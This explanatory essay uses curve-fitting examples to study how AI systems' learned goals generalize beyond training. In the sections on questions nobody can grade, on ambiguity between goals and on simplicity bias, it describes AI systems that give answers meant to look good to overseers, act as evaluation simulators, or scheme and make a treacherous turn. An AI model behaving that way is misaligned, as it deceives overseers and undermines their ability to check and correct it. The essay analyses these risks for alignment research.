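# What neural networks' function extrapolation tells us about how learned goals generalize

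## What extrapolation is and what it has to do with an AI's goals

Extrapolation is the prediction of a quantity for inputs outside the region covered by the known examples. A forester who uses measurements of trees up to thirty years old to estimate the height of a sixty-year-old tree is extrapolating. Estimating the height of a seventeen-year-old tree would be interpolation, because the forester has measured both younger and older trees. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also learn from examples, and a trained network returns an answer for any input of the right format, however far it is from the training examples. Simple mathematical functions are convenient for studying these answers because anyone can work out the correct value and see how far off the network is.

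AI systems that act raise a similar question. Developers train such a system in one set of situations, and people then use it in others. During training, the system's behaviour reliably led to an outcome the developers wanted. In an unfamiliar situation, it might lead to that outcome again or to a different one that merely coincided with it during training. Predicting which it will be is a central problem of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Function extrapolation and goal generalization both concern what a network does beyond its training examples, so studying one could help predict the other, but researchers disagree about how much.

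### Two curves that agree on an interval

The wave sin x rises and falls forever between −1 and 1. Close to x = 0 a polynomial can imitate it very well. The standard recipe, the Taylor polynomial, gives the polynomial the same value, slope, curvature and further derivatives as the sine at zero. Stopping at the ninth power yields

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

where 3! stands for 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. From −π to π, one full cycle of the wave, the two curves look identical on a plot. Further out they part company.

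| x | sin x | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

The gap grows so fast because the first term missing from T is x¹¹/11!, and tripling x multiplies x¹¹ by 177,147.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) opens with this pair of curves, taking [−π, π] as the training range (the inputs that the training examples cover) and [π, 3π] as the region to predict. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that perfect measurements in the training range would distinguish the curves, since the gap of 0.007 is not zero. But suppose n measurements are spread evenly over that range, each with a random error of typical size σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the curves there, about 0.0015 in this case. They prove that no test on such data can guarantee a correct verdict with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ),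 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a hundred measurements with an error of 0.1, that limit is about 53 percent, barely better than guessing. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 50,000 measurements. A single measurement at 2π would be enough to distinguish the curves, because they are twelve units apart there.

There are other candidates besides these two. The essay *alignment as function fitting* points out that one can always construct a function that follows a given trend as closely as one likes within a range and departs from it by as much as one likes outside. However much data we collect from inside the range, some functions of this kind will still fit it.

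### How a network arrives at one curve

A network for this problem takes in the number x and passes it through layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds another adjustable number, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a sum z, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. With a single layer of units the whole network is

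f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + …

where σ now stands for the activation function and the other letters are the adjustable numbers, or parameters. Without the activation functions the sum would collapse into one straight line, however many units it had. They supply the bends.

Training starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the examples, for instance by the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct values. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay whose title is a joking name for deep learning, describes this process as "a curve-fitting technique".

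The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs on [−π, π] have the same loss, whatever they output at 3π. The output at 3π is a by-product of fitting the examples, because the parameters that shape the curve at x = 1 also determine its value at 3π. In a tanh network every unit eventually flattens out, so the curve levels off, as it did when Aguilar and colleagues trained one on the sine. In a ReLU network every unit eventually contributes a straight line, so the curve ends up straight. Both curves continue the training data, but neither follows the sine or the Taylor polynomial.

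Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error as the average loss between the network's prediction and the target function (the true rule behind the examples) over inputs drawn from outside the region that training examples can come from. They also point out that a network's behaviour outside the data need not be arbitrary, even though networks can represent almost any function, because gradient descent does not pick at random among the functions that fit.

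This selectivity is called inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates it with polynomials. Countless high-degree polynomials can pass through the same set of points on a straight line. If the loss includes a penalty on the size of each coefficient, heavier for higher powers, the method returns the straight line for these points, but it can still produce a wiggly curve if the data require one. Wilson calls this a soft bias, a preference that rules nothing out, in contrast with a hard restriction such as allowing only straight lines.

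A bias can suit one target and fail on another. A penalized polynomial can fit the sine closely on [−π, π], but it will grow without bound outside that interval, as every non-constant polynomial does. A method restricted to waves would fit the same points and also get 3π right. A neural network's bias arises from the architecture, the activation function, the format of the inputs and the way gradient descent moves through the possible parameters. No one writes it down as a formula, so finding out what the network favours takes proofs or experiments.

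### From curves to goals

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many systems that take actions. The system, or agent, takes actions and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward function assigns these numbers. The agent acts according to a policy, which is a function from the situation to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

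*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Reaching doors is the intended goal, the outcome that the designers want the system to pursue. Rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in every training maze, so reaching red things is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals require different routes. The reward function contains no mistake, because it always rewarded reaching doors.

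The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour steers towards, whatever its designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues also have a stricter notion, the mesa-objective, which is a criterion that the network represents internally and uses to search among possible outputs. Behaviour is easier to observe than internal search, but a purely behavioural definition can be met trivially. In their example, a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) guards against this by attributing a goal to a system only if it performs some non-trivial task almost as well as possible. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

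Their framework also makes the comparison with curves precise. An agent learns a function whose inputs are situations, or histories of observations, and whose outputs are actions. Two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data but give different outputs on later inputs. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values. The correspondence, line by line, is as follows.

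| Fitting the sine | Training an agent |
|---|---|
| Sampled points in [−π, π] | Situations met in training, with their rewards |
| The fitted curve | The agent's behaviour, or policy |
| sin x | Behaviour that serves the intended goal |
| The Taylor polynomial | Behaviour that serves a proxy goal |
| An input beyond π | A situation unlike those in training |

Function extrapolation applies almost literally to policies, since a policy is a function that a network computes. Its connection to goals is less direct. A goal summarizes a policy, somewhat as "a wave that repeats every 2π" summarizes the sine curve, and anyone who predicts behaviour from a goal assumes that the summary still holds in new situations. The training signal also differs, because a network learning the sine curve is given the correct value at each training point, while a reward only grades what the agent did.

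The tiny gap at π also has a counterpart in goal learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese", and only the few mazes with cheese elsewhere provide evidence against it. Training runs for a limited time and does not always find the best policy, so it may stop with some shortfall in average reward. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of mazes with cheese elsewhere is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, a policy that always heads for the corner can pass as good enough, despite the evidence against it in training. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but it does not model inductive bias and so does not give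 a probability.

"Beyond the range" is harder to define for situations than for numbers. *Alignment as function fitting* suggests numbering all possible images and treating the number as x, but the numbering is arbitrary, and a new image that falls between training examples under one numbering can fall outside them under another. In the sine example, describing each x by the pair (sin x, cos x) makes 3π the same point as π, which the training data cover. A maze with blue doors may likewise have new colours but a familiar layout. Whether a situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike those in training, therefore depends on how it is described, and the description that matters is the one the network's computation responds to.

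Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent's training history is enough to predict what it will pursue in new environments. They consider this pressing because leading models are trained in several stages, some explicitly meant to shape values. In their maze experiments, goals from an early stage could persist through a later one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose to "reduce alignment to generalization". Designers would write down many specific requirements, train on some and test on others. The paper's guarantees cover new requirements drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. In the sine example, this is like a guarantee for new points in [−π, π] but not for 3π.

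### Staying competent and pursuing the intended goal

A wrong prediction at 3π can be described by one number, the size of the error. An agent in the maze with blue doors can fail in two very different ways. It may blunder into walls and reach nothing, or it may cross the maze expertly and stop at a red object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetent behaviour in new situations capability misgeneralization, and the competent pursuit of an unintended goal goal misgeneralization. *2-D Robustness*, a short note, proposes scoring whether a system stays competent and what it then pursues on separate axes. More robustness can be worse, because if a system has learned the wrong goal, one may prefer that it get confused in new surroundings rather than keep its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues,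 2021) explains that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because clumsy pursuit of one goal can look like skilful pursuit of another. Shah and colleagues therefore count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning is enough to make it do the task well. If a few extra examples would make the maze agent go reliably to blue doors, it already had the skill but was pursuing the wrong goal.

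The distinction between goal misgeneralization and a breakdown applies only roughly to curves. A network whose output followed the Taylor polynomial all the way to 3π would be continuing a definite but wrong rule, which resembles goal misgeneralization. A curve that levels off after π follows neither that rule nor the correct one, and looks more like a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues note that the distinction is hard to draw when learning from labelled examples. It can be drawn in reinforcement learning because how the environment works and what earns reward are separate things to learn.

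Training behaviour alone may not answer the second question, what the system pursues. Evan Hubinger said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that when two goals produce identical behaviour in training, the inductive biases of the training process have to determine which one the system learns. Researchers draw three conclusions about what to expect. Some think training data cannot settle which goal a system learns, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Others think networks are biased towards simple functions, and can therefore learn the intended goal where it is the simplest one that fits the data. A third group rejects the comparison between goals and functions, because they think goals do not extend to new situations in the way functions extend to new inputs.

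## The view that training data cannot settle which goal is learned

Any finite set of examples fits more than one function, even when every example is exact. Suppose someone measures the sine curve without error at the points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The function

sin x + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

passes through all of those measurements whatever the number c is, because at each measured point one of the brackets is zero. Everywhere else, c can push the curve as far from the sine as one likes. A further measurement adds a further bracket and leaves c free. Something other than the examples has to favour c = 0. People who think training data cannot settle which goal a system learns believe that the same is true of goals.

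According to the essay that likens alignment to function fitting, extrapolating from data also requires knowing where the data came from. Someone who has measured how far a metal spring stretches under several weights can extend the line to a heavier weight if they know that stretch is proportional to force and that the spring will still be within its elastic range. Neither fact is in the measurements. Partial knowledge can help too. If we know that a process follows either a straight line or a cosine wave of height 1, one exact measurement above 1 rules out the wave. That measurement is enough only because we already knew there were just two candidates.

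The essay argues that good behaviour in training does not, in general, make good behaviour elsewhere more likely. It gives Newtonian mechanics as a counterexample, since the theory fitted observations for a very long time but broke down far enough outside their range. However, the theory also extrapolated successfully when astronomers used it to infer the existence of Neptune before anyone had identified the planet. Bayes' rule gives a more exact account of what good behaviour in training shows. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that evidence. In mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, "it goes to doors" and "it goes to red things" predict the same behaviour, so the ratio is 1 and training leaves the odds between them unchanged. Good behaviour does count against goals that would have produced worse behaviour, such as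 heading for the nearest wall.

### Many motives for painting a barn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apply this reasoning to advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up with a preference for moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from its owner or seeing bright colours, each of which would get the barn painted. They think the most likely result is a jumble of many such preferences.

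The main evidence offered for this view is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to reproduce, and it produced people with various drives that had that effect in ancestral conditions. Sperm and egg banks later made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone has used them for that. The analogy is loose, though, because developers can look for untested situations and add them to the training, whereas sperm banks could not be added to the ancestral environment to see how people would respond.

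If Anyone Builds It also treats an AI's behaviour as a balance among internal drives, which depends partly on how intelligent the system is and how much control it has over its own inputs. If so, a system can leave the training range just by becoming more capable. It could meet a familiar request in a familiar setting and still be out of distribution, because it now has options it never had in training.

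### How much the data can decide

The theorem from Aguilar and colleagues limits how reliably anyone can tell two known processes apart using n noisy measurements from the training range. The limit applies to a rule's success in the worse of the two cases, because a rule that always answers "sine" is right every time if the answer is the sine and never otherwise. With a gap of ε = 0.01 between the processes and a typical measurement error of σ = 0.1, the limit Φ(√n·ε/2σ) has the following values.

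| Measurements (n) | √n·ε/2σ | Highest possible success in the worse case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.9999997 |

The proof treats the n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. Under either process, noise scatters that point equally in all directions around a centre, which is the process's true values at the measured inputs. The distance S between the two centres is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two processes' true values. The best rule picks the nearer centre, and it fails only if noise along the line joining the centres moves the point more than halfway towards the wrong one. Since the noise in any one direction has standard deviation σ, the rule succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). For randomly chosen inputs, S² is on average at most nε². The success probability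 rises more slowly as S² grows, so variation around that average cannot raise the overall success above the stated limit.

The limit applies to every method that uses only data from inside the range. One such method is comparing training losses. Another is cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and scoring the fit on the rest.

Halving σ helps as much as quadrupling n, and once √n·ε is large compared with σ, the limit is so close to 1 that it rules out nothing, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Enough data will therefore distinguish any two given candidates that differ inside the range. Someone defending the stronger claim, that no amount of data is enough, has to keep changing the rival candidate. With 10,000 measurements and an error of 0.1, the limit is still 52 percent for a rival that stays within 0.0001 of the truth. If a rival matches the truth throughout the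 range and departs from it only at the boundary, then ε = 0, and no amount of data from inside the range can improve on a coin toss.

Data from just outside the range can distinguish the candidates with far fewer measurements. Suppose the gap between the candidates grows by at least r for every unit past the boundary. Aguilar and colleagues show that the root-mean-square gap over a strip of width δ is then at least rδ/√3, so a strip of width √3·ε/r is enough to match the gap inside the range. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, four evenly spaced measurements across the first half-unit past the boundary identify the right process more than 99.9 percent of the time. Achieving the same accuracy inside the range would take about 4,700 measurements. The advantage depends on how quickly the candidates separate. The sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by only 0.03 half a unit past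 π and by 0.14 a full unit past it, so distinguishing them takes more points or a wider strip.

Aguilar and colleagues also tried this as a practical method. In 300 trials on sine data, they used two criteria to choose among four ways of representing the input. Scoring the candidates on a segment just beyond the training range selected the right one every time. Cross-validation selected it 244 times and chose a polynomial of degree seven or nine in the other 56. The noise in these trials was too low for the theorem to limit cross-validation, so ambiguity can cause errors in practice even where the data could in principle resolve it.

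A maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door plays the same role for an agent as a measurement past π does for a fitted function. Developers can learn more about which goal the agent has learned from one such maze than from any number of mazes with red doors. But to use this remedy, they must think of varying the colour of the doors and be able to tell which behaviour in the new maze is correct.

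### Questions that nobody can grade

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has concentrated on cases where developers cannot tell. He frames the problem in terms of priors, the probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that a network's inductive bias has the same effect as a prior, although the network keeps no list of hypotheses. Christiano objects that simply fitting a network to data uses the wrong prior, one that does not capture what people believe about the world.

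Beth Barnes illustrates the idea with dog photographs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In a labelled collection, every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the collection to be classified, some huskies are on grass. "Huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs" and "huskies are pictures with a lot of white at the bottom" both fit the labelled photographs. Write Z for an explanation of this kind, x for a photograph and y for its label. The explanation with the highest probability after seeing the photographs is the one that maximizes

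log P(Z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, Z) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, Z)

where P(Z) is its prior probability and each later term measures how well it predicts one label. Both explanations predict the labels equally well, so only P(Z) separates them. A person would give the white-background explanation a tiny prior, even without ever having seen a husky. A network's bias need not agree, and snow may be easier to detect than the shape of a dog.

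Anyone who knows the breed can correct this mistake by adding pictures of huskies on grass. Christiano worries more about questions that no person can answer correctly, such as long-range forecasts that people must act on before they can see whether they were right. A system that gives accurate answers and one that gives whatever answer would look best to its overseers behave differently only on questions that people cannot check. Christiano argues that trying to look good may well be the simpler policy, since it requires only a model of what people can verify, whereas accuracy requires understanding things they cannot. He also fears that a system with some unrelated aim might predict well only as a means to that aim, and stop once nobody could detect the difference.

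No measurement supports this reasoning about what might be simple for a network, but it does explain why more data may not help. Christiano proposes to fix this by changing the source of the generalization. People would search for the set of written assumptions Z that best explains the old data by human standards, use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a network to imitate those answers. The network would then only have to interpolate between human judgements. But Z might have to contain as much knowledge as the network it replaces and still be readable by people. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said on AXRP that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

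### A definition of ambiguity between goals

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn Christiano's concern into a theorem. Latent knowledge is what an AI system knows about things its developers cannot observe, and the problem is to train the system to report it honestly. They describe training as a set of distributions over situations, together with an objective that scores the agent. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between this objective and another if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. For example, a set of training mazes has this ambiguity between reaching doors and reaching red things if every door is red and nothing else is.

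The definition corresponds to a gap of ε = 0 between two curves, so more training of the same kind cannot settle which goal is learned. It does not cover the mouse that finds its cheese in the corner in nearly every maze, because the few mazes with cheese elsewhere make different policies optimal for the two goals. The mouse may still fail to learn from those mazes.

Suppose also that the other objective diverges substantially, meaning that in some new distribution every policy optimal for it scores very badly on the training objective. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method might output any agent that performs optimally in training, it might output one that competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations.

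One of their examples is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples without mistakes, so predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training. The two predictions differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that follows the engineer's judgement an evaluation simulator. They prove that perfect training labels do not rule out such an agent, as long as the engineer would make mistakes elsewhere. If the engineer also makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, so the data settle that the agent learns the unintended goal.

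### Why undetermined does not mean wrong

The impossibility result assumes that training favours no optimally performing agent over another. Friedl and colleagues state this assumption, but real training does not satisfy it, since gradient descent favours some functions over others. Without the assumption, the theorem's "might" is compatible with almost any probability. A method that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would still fail to guarantee honesty. The theorem rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, but a developer also needs to know whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or nine in ten.

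The argument may also prove too much. The formula at the start of this section gives alternatives to the sine both between and beyond the measured points. If the existence of alternatives were by itself a reason to expect mistakes, deep learning could hardly work at all. Image classifiers, for example, would fail on new photographs of the kind they were trained on, and mostly they do not.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that developers can check performance inside the range but not outside it. If developers hold back a random part of the data, the score on that part estimates performance on further data from the same source, whatever the true function is. They have no such check outside the range. Aguilar and colleagues make a similar distinction when they contrast their result with the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns a world where every possible assignment of answers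 to inputs is equally likely. In that world, examples carry no information about any new input, even one between two old ones. The theorem no longer applies if we assume that the true function is smooth, because nearby inputs then have similar answers. That assumption does not help with the choice between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, since both are smooth. Data from beyond the boundary do help with that choice, though they would be useless in the no-free-lunch world.

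So the argument still holds for situations unlike those in training, although its conclusion is weaker than some people who use it want. It shows that success in training does not by itself justify confidence in the system elsewhere, but not that the system will probably go wrong there. A network could happen to continue the sine correctly to 3π even though nothing in its training data guaranteed that it would.

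Yudkowsky and Soares call a jumble of unintended preferences the most likely outcome, which requires the stronger conclusion. Establishing it takes an account of which motives training favours, not just a count of the motives that would get a barn painted. Treating every motive as equally likely is a prior, and its results depend on how one divides motives up, since a liking for bright colours could count as one motive or as a separate one for every shade. The usual reply to the counting argument is that networks are biased towards simple functions, which makes the candidates far from equally likely. That bias favours the intended goal if that goal is the simple one, but Christiano's case of answers that merely look good is a reason to doubt that it always will be.

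Experiments can test how much this matters in practice. If the data do not settle which goal is learned, agents trained where two goals earn the same reward should sometimes pursue the unintended one. Changing the architecture or the random starting values should sometimes change which goal they pursue without changing their training scores. A few training situations where the goals earn different rewards should also affect the learned goal more than many where they earn the same reward. If agents reliably pursued the intended goal under all such changes, the theorems would still be true, but developers would have much less reason to worry about them.

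## The view that networks prefer simple functions and so can learn the intended goal

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out a well-known counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power and pursue a different goal. According to the argument, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI needs one of a few specific goals to behave well without scheming, so more of the systems that earn high reward are schemers.

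Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, matching their training examples but failing on new ones. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. Fixing the 992 training answers removes only about 4,300 of those digits, and nearly all the remaining functions give wrong sums for nearly every other pair. Yet networks trained this way do generalize to new problems. The same reasoning also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions, but they usually generalize better.

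Inferring "these are more likely" from "there are more of these" relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with the motives for painting a barn. Similarly, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is drawn. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Likewise, the probability of a learned goal depends on how training arrives at one. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

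Zack M. Davis, the programmer who described deep learning as curve fitting, shares their objection to counting but not their optimism. He thinks training finds roughly the simplest function that fits the data, but that this function may not be the one we want.

### Many parameter settings for each simple function

Gradient descent searches among parameter settings, and many settings compute the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting to the function it computes.

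This map can be uneven even for a single unit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them output 0 whatever the inputs are. Only one, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1, outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. A random setting therefore gives the constant function 0 about 44 percent of the time, although that function is only one of the sixteen possible functions of two such inputs.

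Valle Pérez and colleagues used sampling to do the same count for a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Across up to ten billion random parameter settings, the r-th most common function appeared with probability about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one accounted for roughly 1 percent of settings. If the pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

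The common functions were also simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue from information theory that the probability of a function f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) measures the function's complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024. Since this is only a ceiling, a simple function can still be rare.

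The bias toward simple functions has to be strong to make a difference, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of this bias in tanh networks by changing the spread of the random starting weights, with a wider spread making it weaker. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked evenly among all the functions fitting the training half did no better than chance on the other half. The strongly biased network did far better when the target function was simple, because its preference for simple functions roughly cancelled the growth in the number of complex ones. The weakly biased network overfitted, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely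 in it as the average function. The number of possible functions therefore matters, but arguments based only on counting them leave out their probabilities, which can differ by even larger factors.

Gradient descent does not draw weight settings at random, so it could favor some settings over others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured the difference between gradient descent and random draws in small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how accurately a typical setting classifies new images if it classifies every training image correctly. The results below are for a network with about 76,000 weights trained on handwritten digits.

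| Training images | Accuracy of a typical random setting that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Chance would be 10 percent. The gap shrank with more data in most of the networks tested, but it did not disappear. The parameter-function map therefore explains much of why networks generalize, and gradient descent also contributes, especially when examples are few. Gradient descent's contribution could matter for goals, because even a long training run may contain few situations where two goals lead to different behavior.

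Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trained a "poisoned" image classifier to fit its training images but do badly on a set of held-out ones. By the end of training, the region of parameter settings that behaved like the poisoned network was smaller than the corresponding region for a normal network, as one would expect if networks that generalize well occupy larger regions. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger region. Scherlis and Belrose call for more research before anyone confirms or refutes a specific version of the hypothesis.

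The results of these experiments rebut the argument that networks should overfit. But all the new inputs came from the same source as the training inputs, so the results do not show what a network does beyond its training range. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test set looks fairly different. But such a test set is a milder challenge than a situation where an intended goal and its proxy require opposite actions.

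### Slow waves before fast ones

A second mechanism is the order in which a network learns. Any reasonably smooth curve over the training range is a sum of low-frequency (slow) and high-frequency (fast) waves. Gradient descent usually fits the low-frequency waves first, a tendency known as spectral bias.

The calculation is easiest for very wide networks, whose outputs respond almost linearly to the small parameter changes that training makes. In this case, called the kernel approximation, a training step that corrects the output for one example also shifts the outputs for the others by predictable amounts. The network's error on the examples then splits into components that shrink independently. With step size η, each step leaves a fraction 1 − ηλ of a component, where λ is the component's eigenvalue, so about exp(−ηλt) of it remains after t steps. With common networks and evenly spread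 inputs, low-frequency components tend to have larger eigenvalues, so they shrink faster.

Suppose η is 0.01, and a slow wave has λ = 1 while a fast one has λ = 0.01. After 500 steps, 0.7 percent of the error in the slow wave remains (exp(−5)), compared with 95 percent of the error in the fast one (exp(−0.05)). Getting the error below 1 percent of its starting value takes about 460 steps for the slow wave and 46,000 for the fast one.

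With enough steps the network fits both, so speed alone does not determine the final curve. But the eigenvalues also affect which function the network learns when more than one fits the data. At ten evenly spaced points over one cycle, starting at x = 0, sin x and sin 11x have exactly the same values. Imagine a network that can use only these two waves and starts with none of either. Each training step adds a hundred times as much sin x as sin 11x, because the eigenvalue for sin x is a hundred times as large. Training stops when the two amounts add up to 1, which gives about 0.99 sin x + 0.01 sin 11x, even though sin 11x alone would fit the data equally well.

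A preference for slow waves helps predict a network's outputs between the training points, but is much less useful for predicting them beyond those points. Over [−π, π], the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial are almost the same curve, so they contain almost the same mixture of slow and fast waves there. The preference therefore gives little reason to expect the network to follow one rather than the other at 3π.

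### Is a sudden turn to bad behaviour a fast wave?

Belrose and Pope use spectral bias, the bias of neural networks against high-frequency functions, as an argument against scheming. A high-frequency function is one whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little. A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it sees a chance to escape and then acts against its developers, requires such a function because the AI's behaviour must change drastically in response to subtle cues. If the argument works, it rules out much more than counting goals could, since it applies whatever the schemer's goal is.

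The difficulty is measuring how much the input has changed. For a curve, the change is a distance along the x-axis. A language model's input is text, and adding the word "not" to a long request changes very little of the text but reverses the right response. Language models learn to respond to such words because their training data reward it. A commenter on an article from AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI safety, found the argument too vague because it is unclear how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency pieces or tell whether the result is itself low-frequency. The commenter thought opposing claims were just as vague, such as the claim that pursuing a single goal as effectively as possible has a short description.

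A sudden change in actions can also come from a rule that never changes. The agent that goes to red things follows the same rule in every maze, but if the door turns blue and a red object lies in the opposite corner, it abruptly stops going to the door. Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers, who pursue the same goal during and after training. The turn counts as a fast wave if one describes the agent by its actions, but not if one describes it by the rule behind them. The argument also does not apply to most cases of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has confused doors with red things is not waiting for an opportunity.

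Spectral bias is well supported as an account of how networks fit curves, but using it as evidence against scheming relies on an analogy that nobody has tested. To test it, someone would have to define frequency for a real system's inputs and check whether frequency predicts which changes in behaviour the system learns easily.

### The simplest fit may be a proxy

Even if training reliably finds the simplest function that fits the data, whether the network learns the intended goal depends on what counts as simple for a network. A person with a calculator may find sin x simple. A ReLU network can produce y = x exactly with two units, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but it needs a new bend for every peak and trough of sin x, and so infinitely many for the whole wave. If the input is the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, the network needs no bends to produce sin x, because it is already one of the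 inputs.

Proxy goals have the same advantage when they depend on something easier to detect. In the red-door mazes, a network can pick out red directly from the values in the image, but to recognize a door it has to combine edges and their arrangement. A bias towards simplicity would then make the network more likely to learn the proxy. Mingard and colleagues found something comparable for functions when they trained the strongly biased network from 1,000 random starts. The function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target, so the bias that prevented overfitting also made the network miss part of the rule.

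Carlsmith's answer to Belrose and Pope starts from a similar uncertainty. He favours a "hazy" counting argument, in which scheming gets substantial probability because many goals could lead to it and we don't know what training favours. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, Chinese is a reasonable guess. Learning that Bob went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses would show that he has preferences about leisure, but not what he likes to eat. Similarly, the absence of overfitting shows that training favours some functions over others, but to conclude that it disfavours schemers, someone has to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it.

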